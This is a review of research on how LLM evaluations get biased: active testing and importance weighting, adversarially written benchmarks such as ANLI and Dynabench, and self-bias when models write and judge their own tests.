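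Longer written answers make selection harder. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let models write freely before extracting a final answer. On four benchmarks, R_LURE did no better than random sampling. The surrogate was often confident on questions where the target was unsure, so it rarely picked them, and the few it did pick had such large weights that they dominated the estimate. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) keeps R_LURE but turns the questions into a simpler classification task for the surrogate.

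Liu and colleagues instead sort the questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers vary over ten attempts. They sample at random within each group and weight the groups by size, as in the 4.8% example. This saved 22.9% of the labels on average. With GPT-5.4 nano as the surrogate for GPT-5.4, for instance, 22 labels on a set of graduate-level science questions were as good as 30 random ones. These savings are useful but much smaller than those for images. The surrogates in these comparisons all came from the target's own family, so the results don't show whether an unrelated model would do better.

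### What weights cannot recover

Like Kim and Wang's weighting method, these corrections require every prompt to have some chance of being selected. Farquhar and colleagues calculate that if the selection method excludes part of the pool, the estimate falls short, on average, by exactly what the excluded prompts would have contributed. If the method never selects any of the 100 risky prompts, R_LURE averages 1.8% instead of 4.8%, however many of the others the pharmacists check. The excluded prompts are in effect counted as safe, so leaving them out can only lower the estimate.

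Sampling can skip prompts that the model handles safely, because they add no failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), on estimating very low error rates, therefore requires only that the sampling can reach every case that might fail. But a developer who doesn't yet know where the model fails can be sure of meeting this weaker condition only by giving every prompt some chance of being selected.

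That is easy to arrange within a fixed pool, because the selection method can pick at random some of the time and use its own criteria otherwise. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) does this for 5% of picks by default, so every question has at least a twentieth of the chance it would have under random selection, and no weight can exceed 20. The method uses earlier models' results to choose questions for a new model. Random sampling needed up to five times as many questions to produce a confidence interval of the same width. However, the interval covers only the model's accuracy on that bank of questions, and Wu and colleagues note that the bank may not represent what users ask.

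A model that drafts prompts from scratch has no such pool. The correction weights each prompt by how often it should appear relative to how often the method picks it. In a pool of 1,000 prompts, each should appear one time in a thousand. For a newly drafted prompt, the developer might be able to calculate how likely the generator was to write it, because a language model assigns a probability to each word it writes. But later filtering changes that probability, and nobody knows how likely a user is to send those exact words, so the developer can't calculate the weight.

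Weighting is more practical for a model's responses to a fixed prompt, because the target model supplies the probability of each response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used weighting to estimate how often models respond harmfully to requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful prompts. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Such methods help most when failures are rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that, with the same number of labels, ordinary sampling found no failures for most of the failure rates it studied.

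None of these methods can recover a kind of prompt that the generator never wrote. If a model had drafted the pool in the example and written only the 900 easy prompts, checking all of them would give a failure rate of exactly 2%. But if a tenth of real requests resembled the 100 missing risky prompts, the true rate would be 4.8%.

### When another model inherits the cases

Data sets often outlast the models that helped to select them. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) trained one model on examples chosen by another and compared the result with training on the same number of random examples. In text classification, the chosen examples gave better results in only 37.5% of comparisons, compared with 60.9% when a model trained on its own choices.

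Many of the differences were small. For example, one neural network trained on a tenth of a set of film reviews reached 63.1% accuracy with examples it had chosen itself, 63.0% with random examples and 62.0% with examples chosen by a simpler model. In a second task, which was to find names of people and places in text, the chosen examples did at least as well as random ones in every comparison, even when a different model had chosen them. Whether a selection transfers to another model therefore seems to depend on the task. Lowell and colleagues add that a team can't tell whether the selection helped without labelling a fairly large random sample, which is the work that active learning is meant to avoid.

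These experiments studied training and used small models, so they don't measure how far off a score on an inherited test is. In theory, R_LURE still gives an unbiased estimate for a new model, though perhaps a less precise one, because its weights depend only on how the selection method picked the cases. But the developer needs a record of the selection probabilities to calculate those weights. Without that record, the new model's score is a plain average over cases that suited the old one.

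## Experiments in which people wrote tests against a model

A model can shape a test even when people write every case. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers built several tests by having people write questions while an adversary model answered them, and keeping the questions it got wrong. Most of these tests measured reading comprehension, not safety, and the models were far weaker than current ones. The tests are still useful evidence because the researchers gave the same questions to other models and could compare the scores.

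### Writing, fooling and checking

The best-known example is *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement true, false or neither. Each writer received a passage and one of these three labels, and wrote a statement to fit. The writer then saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model chose the right label, the writer tried again until it chose a wrong one, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

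Two other people then checked the label, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. If two checkers agreed with the writer, the case counted as a confirmed error. For example, one passage defined melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to ranged weapons. The writer, who needed a false statement, wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled it true, but two of the three checkers confirmed it was false.

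After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new cases and started again. In round 1, people wrote tests against BERT, an early language model. In rounds 2 and 3, they wrote against a group of copies of RoBERTa, a stronger model, and the software picked one copy at random for each attempt.

| Round | Adversary model | Confirmed errors, as a share of statements written | Average tries per passage | Adversary's score on the finished test |
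|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 0.0% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 6.4 | 19.3% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 8.6% | 6.4 | 20.4% |

The small rise in round 3 came with a wider range of passages, including news, fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell to 6.9%.

In rounds 2 and 3, the model disagreed with the writer's label on about 17% of statements, but the checkers confirmed only about half of these disagreements as errors. Without this check, a developer would have counted roughly twice as many failures.

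In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform with four tasks. They give one confirmed error rate per task, not one per round: 33.2% for natural language inference, 33.7% for answering questions, 35.0% for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 43.9% for detecting hate speech. They warn that the tasks used different models and interfaces, so the rates may not be comparable. The 33.2% rate is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 9.5% in *Adversarial NLI*, which supplied nearly all of the cases for that task. The errors seem to have been counted differently in the two papers.

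Hate speech detection is the closest of the four to a safety test. Kiela and colleagues hired and trained analysts for this task instead of using crowdworkers. For about half the entries in the last three rounds, the analysts also made a small edit that reversed the correct label, which helps to locate the model's decision boundary. The model's error rate fell over the four rounds, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

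In all four tasks, the model either chooses from a fixed set of labels or finds a short answer in a passage. Kiela and colleagues note that it is harder to show a model was wrong when it writes freely, and they suggest asking the annotator whether the reply is good enough. Most safety tests of chat models would need this kind of judgement.

### How far the adversary's score falls

BERT scored 0.0% on the round 1 test, which contained only its own errors, while RoBERTa, trained for the task on the same data, scored 47.6%. On MNLI, an ordinary test of the same skill, the two were only about four points apart, at 86.7% and 90.8%.

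The order reversed when RoBERTa became the adversary. RoBERTa scored 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3, well below the 33% expected from random guessing. Its scores were above zero only because a statement that fooled one copy of RoBERTa didn't always fool another. BERT, with similar training, scored 32.6% and 33.4%, which was no better than guessing but still 13 points higher than RoBERTa, the stronger model.

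More training reduced the gap but did not remove it. After Nie and colleagues trained several models on the cases from all three rounds, RoBERTa did better than XLNet, another model of the period, on ordinary tests and on round 1. But XLNet did better by 1.8 points on round 2 and 3.9 points on round 3, the two rounds that people had written against RoBERTa.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect more systematically. They used *adversarial filtering*, which starts from an existing test and removes the cases that are easy for a chosen adversary. Their method works as follows:

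1. Train the adversary briefly on the task, and record the list of numbers with which it represents each question internally.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers to answer from those numbers alone, each on a different random part of the training data.
3. Remove every test question that at least 75% of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat until a pass finds few easy questions left to remove.

Phang and colleagues used each of 18 adversary models to filter four tests, two of natural language inference and two of common sense, and then ran all 18 models on every filtered version. The first pass of filtering usually removed more than half of the test. Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

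They then compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version it had filtered. Nearly all the models fell, most by several places, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. The copy that did the filtering and the copy that took the test started from the same general-purpose model but were trained separately for the task. The penalty therefore extends to models closely related to the adversary, and a developer can't avoid it by testing a slightly different version.

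Filtering also changed the ranking of the other models, and the ranking depended on which adversary did the filtering. Some of this may be noise, because the strongest adversaries left all the scores on the two inference tests in a narrow range, where a few answers can move a model several places. On the two common-sense tests, which were harder to begin with, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

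Phang and colleagues saw similar signs in tests written by people. On rounds 2 and 3 of *Adversarial NLI*, for instance, most models scored at the level of guessing and RoBERTa scored clearly below it. But the researchers drew no strong conclusion, because such tests are expensive to write by hand and few exist. Only two of the 18 models, BERT and RoBERTa, had served as adversaries for them. Neither was among the strongest models, which had distorted the rankings most in the filtering experiments.

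### A randomised comparison

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model called ELECTRA, or questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same Wikipedia passages and earned a base pay of $0.75 per five questions. Workers facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it. The study involved 984 workers, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

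The design separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the successful attempts. BERT gave exactly the right answer to 32.5% of the questions people wrote with no model present. It scored 29.6% on a random selection of the questions people wrote to fool it, successful or not, and 0.0% on the successful ones alone. RoBERTa, which had no part in the process, scored 32.7%, 28.6% and 7.3% on the same three sets, which shows that the two models' errors overlap heavily.

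Trying to fool BERT thus lowered both scores by only three or four points, and nearly all of the drop came from discarding the questions that BERT answered correctly. A developer who pays people to attack a model could avoid much of the distortion by keeping every valid attempt, including the failed ones.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained new copies of all three models on the questions written without a model present. These copies allow a fairer comparison because none of them had answered the writers' questions during collection.

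| Test questions | BERT | ELECTRA | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with no model present | 68.6% | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| Fooled an earlier copy of BERT | 33.6% | 39.2% | 42.9% |

All three did much worse on the second set, but BERT's score fell the most, by 35.0 points, compared with 30.1 for ELECTRA and 31.5 for RoBERTa. By this measure, the self-bias against the new copy of BERT was between 3.5 and 5 points. That is much smaller than the penalty for the original copy, but it is large enough to mislead a buyer. BERT and ELECTRA were almost equal on ordinary questions, yet a buyer who saw only the second row would think ELECTRA clearly better.

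### What drops out and what piles up

Writers who earn a bonus for fooling a model soon learn what it does well and stop asking about it. Of 1,130 questions written with no model present, 148 began with "when", compared with only 50 of the 1,130 questions that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates and that the writers noticed. A later model that handled dates badly would lose few points on such a test, because few of the questions would ask about them.

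The adversary's training can also change how often each kind of reasoning appears in the tests. In a sample from *Adversarial NLI*, 38% of round 1 cases involved reasoning about numbers, such as working out someone's age. The share was 32% in round 2 and fell sharply in round 3, after the adversary had trained on the earlier cases. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, expected writers to explore widely at first and then converge on the kinds of reasoning that the particular adversary handles poorly.

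Filtering also leaves a higher share of cases with doubtful labels. The MNLI test records how five people labelled each case, and on average 88.5% of them agreed. Agreement was 73.2% among the cases that survived filtering by Phang and colleagues' strongest adversary, compared with about 91% among those that the first pass removed. The survivors might be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the agreement figures don't show which.

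In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) prove that repeated rounds can produce the same build-up in a task where a small share of cases have random labels. No model can predict a random label, so these cases keep appearing among the errors, and every round adds more of them. If they are more common than the errors a model would otherwise make, they come to fill a substantial part of the data. The same could happen in a safety test with requests where reasonable people disagree about whether a reply is harmful, because any fixed label will make some models look wrong.

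### Whether more rounds solve the problem

If writers kept writing tests against a model that improved after every round, they might eventually cover everything important, and the choice of the first adversary would stop mattering. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies that train models on the cases from different procedures and compare how well the models do on an independent test.

A single round gives mixed results. Kaushik and colleagues tested models on 12 outside sets of questions. BERT did significantly better on nine of them when trained on ordinary questions than on questions written to fool it. The adversarial questions helped mainly on other adversarial tests. But in *Models in the Loop* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues used training sets of only 2,000 questions and found that adversarial questions led to a higher average score than ordinary ones on a similar collection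 of outside tests, 58.8 compared with 52.0. They suggest that small training sets benefit more from the extra variety.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write statements over 20 rounds. To keep this affordable, they used just ten passages, from scientific, historical and other books. One group wrote with no model, a second wrote against a fixed model, and a third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and other workers checked the labels. The final test was about 1,000 statements that researchers had written without a model, so it favoured none of the three methods.

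For the first four rounds, ordinary writing gave the best results. By round 20, the group writing against the retrained model was ahead, and a model trained on that group's data made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the ordinary data. The group writing against the fixed model came second. The best model scored 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Each checked case cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues calculate that the checked cases were better value.

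The advantage partly carried over to ALBERT, a model that was not used in collecting the data. It scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary data and 85.8% after training on the data from the retrained model's group, or about 16% fewer errors. On tests with other passages, all three kinds of data gave similar results. Twenty rounds therefore covered the ten passages better than ordinary writing did, but did not make the models more reliable in general.

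Shirali and colleagues' theory gives one reason why progress can stall. They assume that every model is wrong on at most a small share ε of the data it trains on, that writers can find all of its errors, and that the labels are correct. If the original data also matches real use, a simple version of their argument goes like this:

- The second round's data is half original cases and half errors of the first model. The second model is wrong on at most ε of the whole, so it is wrong on at most 2ε of either half. The first model's errors make up at most ε of all cases, so both models are wrong together on at most 2ε² of cases.
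- The third round's data is a third original cases, a third errors of the first model and a third errors of the second. The third model is wrong on at most 3ε of each part. It therefore shares at most 3ε² with the first model and, because the second may be wrong on 2ε of the original cases, at most 6ε² with the second.
- A majority vote of the three models fails only where at least two of them are wrong, which is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε² of cases.

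If ε is 1%, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of cases, so three rounds can bring a large improvement. But Shirali and colleagues prove that more rounds don't guarantee a much lower error. Each round adds a new set of errors to the data, so the earlier sets make up a smaller share of it. A new model can then do badly on an old set and still be right on nearly all of the data. In the worst case, the error stays at or above ε²/8 no matter how many rounds are run.

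They also simulated the process with an image test and a language test. Errors stopped falling before they reached zero, although zero was achievable. A more elaborate design runs the three-round process three times, with each run learning from the errors of the previous ones. This can reduce the error to the order of ε³, but it needs nine rounds of collection and is harder to organise.

Wallace and colleagues' gains after round four don't contradict this, because the limit is on what is guaranteed, and a particular project can do better. Their scores had also begun to level off by round 20, so they stopped there.

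### When a generator helps the writer

Phang and colleagues warned that models that help write examples could create an undesirable feedback loop. Bartolo and colleagues tested this kind of help in 20 versions of an experiment, collecting 2,000 checked questions in each. A generator suggested questions about a Wikipedia passage, and crowdworkers could accept, edit or ignore them. The crowdworkers were trying to fool a version of ELECTRA that had extra training to make this hard.

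Without suggestions, writers trying to fool the model succeeded on 1.86% of questions, and each success took about 81 minutes. Writers did best when a generator trained on older adversarial questions suggested both questions and answers, and software showed them the suggestions that ELECTRA got most wrong. Their success rate then rose to about 9.5%, and each success took as little as 11 minutes. The fastest version cut the time per question by 37%.

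When writers were not trying to fool a model, ELECTRA failed on 0.63% of the questions they wrote without suggestions and 0.62% of those they wrote with a generator's most likely suggestions. It failed on 4.02% when the software instead picked suggestions that ELECTRA answered badly. The generator and the instructions were the same in the last two cases, and Bartolo and colleagues assigned the workers at random. Having people write a test therefore doesn't make it independent of a model used to choose the suggestions they see. The selection made ELECTRA look worse in this experiment, but a tool that suggested only questions it could answer correctly might well make it look better, even if a person approved every one.

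### Is the test measuring an ability or a model's errors?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test, because another model can score well by making different mistakes. Suppose models A and B each fail on 5% of requests, but never on the same ones. On a test made up of the requests A failed, A fails every time and B never does, although the two are equally good. Bowman and Dahl fear that researchers would respond by making their models different rather than better, for example by avoiding the training data of the model the test was written against.

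Their second complaint is that the method removes from the test skills that the adversary can already handle, even though the task requires them. They would prefer large, carefully labelled tests that cover the full range of a task. They do think occasional competitions could be useful, in which people attack several systems and compare how hard each one is to fool. Each model would have its own attackers, so none would be tested on examples aimed at another.

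Kiela and colleagues had answers to several of these points. They argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems that people rely on, and that ordinary tests had made models look better than they were. They recommend using several models with different designs as adversaries so that a test doesn't follow one model too closely, and they had begun to do this in a fourth round of *Adversarial NLI*. They would also keep the tests from every earlier round and add ordinary ones, to show whether a new model has lost an old skill. They concede that nobody can include models that don't exist yet, but hope that a varied group of current models will be close enough.

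They also note that *Adversarial NLI* had not produced dramatically different results across models. That is roughly true of models that had trained on all three rounds, but not of the adversaries, since BERT scored zero in round 1. Using several adversaries should spread the penalty more evenly. Phang and colleagues agree, but point out that it would not stop disputed labels from building up, which happened with every adversary they tried.

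Work by Wallace and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on Dynabench, is relevant to the criticism that these tests become narrow. Statements written against the retrained model used more varied vocabulary than ordinary ones and resembled each other less, while those written against the fixed model resembled each other slightly more than ordinary ones did. Bowman and Dahl's concern therefore seems best founded when the model never changes, which is also the way to build a test that takes the fewest resources.

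A developer's most likely mistake is to see progress where there is little. When Nie and colleagues added the round 1 training cases to BERT's training data, its score on the round 1 test rose from 0.0% to 44.2%. Its score rose only from 28.9% to 32.6% on the round 2 test, and fell from 86.7% to 86.3% on MNLI. A safety team that collects the current model's failures and tests its successor on them should likewise expect a large improvement, even if the successor fails just as often in real use.

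In all these experiments, the adversary does badly because the researchers kept the cases it got wrong. If they had kept the cases it got right, the tests would have favoured it.

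## Experiments in which models take tests they wrote

When a model writes a test and nobody selects questions based on the model's mistakes, the bias tends to favour the model. Several groups have measured this since 2025, using mathematics, translation, reading and similar tasks. Their results concern capability, so applying them to safety takes some judgement, but they are still the most direct evidence on whether a model gains from writing its own test.

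### A model's lead on its own test

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests in mathematics and language understanding. Every model then took every test. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers compared each model with a group of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

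self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-made test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 66% on a human-made test where the reference models average 60%, which gives it a relative score of 1.10. On its own test it scores 84% and the reference models average 70%, which gives 1.20, so its self-bias is 0.10. If its own test had only been easier, the model would have scored 77% (1.10 × 70%), so the other seven percentage points are self-bias.

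The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. When Yuan and colleagues drew the reference models from a larger pool of 16, the averages were 0.121 in mathematics, 0.080 in language understanding and 0.110 in a third task, common-sense reasoning. A simpler method of generating questions, without the steps in which the model corrects its own work, raised the averages to 0.143 in mathematics and 0.115 in language understanding and left the average in common-sense reasoning almost unchanged.

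The human-made tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro, are public, which makes them an imperfect baseline. A statistical check found signs that two of the seven models had been trained on the mathematics questions and four on the language questions. A model trained on the questions scores too high on the human-made test, so its self-bias comes out too low and the other models' self-bias comes out too high. These errors cancel in the seven-model average, because the seven relative scores on any one test always average 1. The figure of 0.103 therefore means that models scored about 10% above the group average on their own mathematics tests, regardless of whether they had been trained on the human-made questions. The figures for individual models are less trustworthy.

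### Labels, questions and wording

Yuan and colleagues then let each model supply only one ingredient of the test at a time.

| What the model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only (it rephrased human questions) | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions only | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Labels only (it answered human questions) | 0.092 | 0.055 |
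| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Labels account for 67% of the sum of the three parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These shares are rough, because in both subjects the parts add up to more than the self-bias of the whole test. But the large share from labels is consistent with the proof that self-labelling raises scores on average. About 12% of the labels in the generated mathematics tests were wrong.

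The small effect of question choice deserves more caution. To isolate it, Yuan and colleagues needed a separate annotator to rephrase and label each model's questions. They used OpenAI's o3-mini because human annotators would have cost too much. Two of the seven models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, belong to the same family as o3-mini, and any mistakes they share with o3-mini would count as correct answers.

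The models also had little room to avoid their weak points, because each had to write 50 questions for every sub-task, such as algebra. A model that draws up its own list of harms for a safety test has much more freedom, so its choice of questions could matter more.

### Three models that each come first

Translation has no single right answer, so someone has to judge the results, as in most safety tests of chat models. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, a study from Google and ETH Zurich, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 short texts for every translation direction. All three models translated all the texts, and each model scored the translations of the texts it had written from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the scores into ranks, shown here as averages for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish.

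| Translator | Rank on Gemini's test | Rank on GPT-4.1's test | Rank on Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on the test it wrote. Claude came last on the other two tests, but a buyer who saw only Claude's test would choose Claude.

Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as the gap between a model's rank on its own test and its average rank on the tests written by the other two models. Claude ranked 1.12 on its own test and 1.67 on the others, a gain of 0.55 places. GPT-4.1 gained 0.29 places and Gemini 0.26. Of the 12 combinations of model and language, only Gemini on Kurdish showed no gain. This measure has no human-made baseline, so it relies on the other two models' tests being roughly right.

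### Writing the test and judging it

To separate writing the texts from scoring the translations, Xu and colleagues had the models write the texts but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a specialised translation-scoring model. They treat it as independent of all three models, although Google developed both MetricX and Gemini. In another experiment, the models judged translations of texts that people had written.

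| Role of the model | Gain for Gemini, in places | Gain for GPT-4.1 | Gain for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Judges translations of human-written texts | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Writes and judges | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Every model showed more self-bias when it did both jobs than when it only did the writing, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound. The middle row fits that conclusion less well, because Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves more as judges of human-written texts than when they did both jobs. The texts were different, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but judging seems to contribute at least as much as writing. A developer who kept the model-written questions but used an unrelated judge would probably remove much, but not all, of the self-bias.

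Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, call a judge's tendency to favour its own output *self-preference*. They distinguish it from *self-recognition*, a judge's ability to tell its own text from text by other models or people, and they don't claim that a model has any concept of itself. By their definitions, self-preference and self-recognition can each exist without the other. For example, a judge might favour a familiar style without being able to identify the author. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's own output is sometimes better, so self-preference isn't always a mistake.

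The problem is older than chat models. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) tested 20 automatic scorers of news summaries. These scorers grade a summary by the probability a language model assigns to its wording, which favors summaries written by that same model. The bias was stronger when the scorer had only the original article to compare with than when it also had a summary written by a person. A reliable answer key may therefore reduce a judge's bias.

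### Avoiding what it can't translate

Xu and colleagues tested something close to the central worry about self-made tests, that a model avoids its own weak points. In their original prompt, they asked models to write a text and then a reference translation of it. They suspected that a model given this task would avoid texts it couldn't translate well, an effect they call *translatability bias*. To check, they also asked the models for texts alone, and compared how well the models translated their own texts from each prompt. The table gives MetricX error scores, so lower is better.

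| Writer and language | Asked for a text alone | Asked for a text and its translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Bemba | 8.49 | 2.73 |
| GPT-4.1, Bemba | 5.33 | 4.76 |
| Claude, Bemba | 4.07 | 3.89 |
| Gemini, Aymara | 12.9 | 7.54 |
| GPT-4.1, Aymara | 10.4 | 9.60 |
| Claude, Aymara | 8.29 | 8.13 |

All six comparisons show a change in the same direction. Gemini's error score in Bemba fell by two-thirds, GPT-4.1's fell by about a tenth, and Claude's hardly changed. The prompt asked the model to write the text first, so whatever made the texts easier took effect before the model translated anything.

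Developers of safety tests do something similar when they ask a model to write a risky request together with the ideal reply. If the effect carries over, the model will tend to write requests it can already answer well, such as the one about ibuprofen and warfarin in the medication test.

The comparison doesn't show that the models specifically avoided their own weak points. Xu and colleagues don't give the other models' scores on the same texts, so the texts may have become easier for every model. Some of Gemini's improvement may also have come from fewer repetitive texts. When Gemini wrote texts without translations, 22.3% of them fell into long loops of repeated words, and having to produce a translation as well might have kept it to normal prose.

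Self-bias also persisted when the researchers dropped the translation from the prompt. In Bemba, Gemini's gain from writing and judging the test fell from 0.59 places to 0.52, but GPT-4.1's rose from 0.20 to 0.25 and Claude's from 0.62 to 0.76. If translatability bias had mainly helped the model that wrote the texts, all three gains should have shrunk. It seems more likely that the texts became easier for all three models. That would not change a buyer's ranking of the models, but it could mislead a developer who uses a fixed limit to decide whether to release one.

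### Habits of style

A model might also do well on its own texts because it handles its own writing habits better than other models do. Xu and colleagues found that each model's texts on different topics resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even though the prompts also varied the length and style.

The garbled texts are the most extreme case. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, on mobile phones, repeated a single word dozens of times, and Gemini translated it into two tidy sentences. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model handles its own garbled text better than other models do. The evidence for this is thin, since the repetition remained in 90.4% of Gemini's translations of these Aymara texts and 94.2% of each other model's, a difference of two texts out of 52.

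Sorting the texts by variety gave firmer evidence. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers took the 50 most like the model's other texts and the 50 least like them, and scored both sets with MetricX. The gain from writing the test was smaller on the least similar texts, falling from 0.24 places to 0.17 for Gemini, from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from 0.21 to slightly below zero for Claude. When the models also judged the translations, variety made no significant difference to GPT-4.1's self-bias.

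Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English. With English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no model gained more than 0.15 places, and four of the six results put the model that wrote the texts at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues attribute this to all three models writing varied English, which leaves no distinctive pattern for a model to exploit in its own texts.

Scores close to the maximum can also hide self-bias. For translation from Chinese into English, every average score was between 5.5 and 6 on the six-point scale. Each model still scored highest on its own test, but Gemini, for example, led both rivals by only 6.000 to 5.998.

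In a second experiment, which is closer to a safety test, the models wrote prompts for a chatbot and judged the replies. Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias with English prompts, but favoured themselves by 0.39 and 0.18 places with Bemba prompts. GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about 0.2 places in English, Korean and Bemba, so a developer who tests in English can't assume that self-bias is negligible.

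### Valid questions that are too easy

A test can make models in general look better than they are without favouring the model that wrote it. For example, Gill and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo imitate the reading tests CondaQA, which covers negation, and DROP, which covers quantities. Both include edits, small changes meant to catch a model that hasn't understood the passage. In one CondaQA passage, a man loses nearly all his possessions except a guitar and a car. The edited passage adds the guitar to the losses, so the model has to change its answer about whether he could still play it.

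When the researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo the original instructions for crowdworkers, it wrote mostly invalid questions. The researchers then wrote new prompts, had the model generate eight questions per passage, and used further calls to the model to filter the questions. One of the researchers judged that 73% of the questions in the final CondaQA sample and 89% in the final DROP sample were valid.

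Sixteen language-technology researchers then judged whether generated or human-written material better followed the guidelines. They preferred the generated version more often for the questions in both tests and for all three kinds of CondaQA edit. For the DROP edits they preferred the human version, by 34.4% to 18.8% with the rest tied, but the preference reversed among edits that both the reviewer and one of the paper's authors considered valid. Gill and colleagues think the generated material did well because it was simpler and followed the guidelines closely.

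It was also easier. The table gives accuracy for CondaQA and a word-overlap score for DROP, both out of 100.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (the generator) | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
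| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models scored higher on the generated questions. On a stricter measure, which requires correct answers for a CondaQA passage and all three of its edited versions, only Llama-3.3-70B scored lower, falling from 51.2 to 36.4. The ranking on CondaQA changed a good deal, with GPT-4o moving from last to first. On DROP the ranking stayed the same, although every score rose by at least 16 points.

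GPT-4-Turbo gained no clear advantage from having written the questions. By Yuan and colleagues' measure, with these five models as the reference group, its self-bias was about −0.05 on CondaQA and +0.03 on DROP. A likely reason is that paid annotators answered every generated question, and Gill and colleagues kept only those on which at least two of three annotators agreed. This made GPT-4-Turbo's own mistakes much less likely to enter the answer key.

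The reviewers' preferences are perhaps the most worrying result for safety testing. Experts who looked at the generated questions one by one found them as good as the human-written ones or better, but could not see that the set as a whole was too easy. Pharmacists who approved every question in the medication test could miss the same problem. GPT-4-Turbo is an old model and a current one might write harder questions, but a reviewer would still have to measure difficulty separately from validity.

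### Generated tests that keep the ranking

Other studies are more encouraging. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for judge models. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document and planted a single flaw in one conversation in each pair, such as a reply that evades the question. The judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 came second of 21 judges and Claude Opus 4.7 came eleventh.

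Tang and colleagues then had Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead. GPT-5.5 fell to seventh place and Opus 4.7 rose to third, but the other 19 judges kept nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.98, where 1 means identical). Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

The second test had only 107 usable pairs, and the judges ranked third to ninth on the original test were within 93 points of each other on a scale spanning almost 1,200, so a few rankings can change by chance. Opus 4.7's rise is harder to attribute to chance, because it was originally more than 200 points behind third place.

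The generator still benefited in this test, even though the prompt fixed the correct answer before the generator wrote anything. A plausible reason is that a model writes a deliberately evasive reply to fit its own idea of evasion, then applies the same idea when it acts as the judge. A model that writes harmful requests to fit its own idea of harm might have a similar advantage when it filters them or judges the replies.

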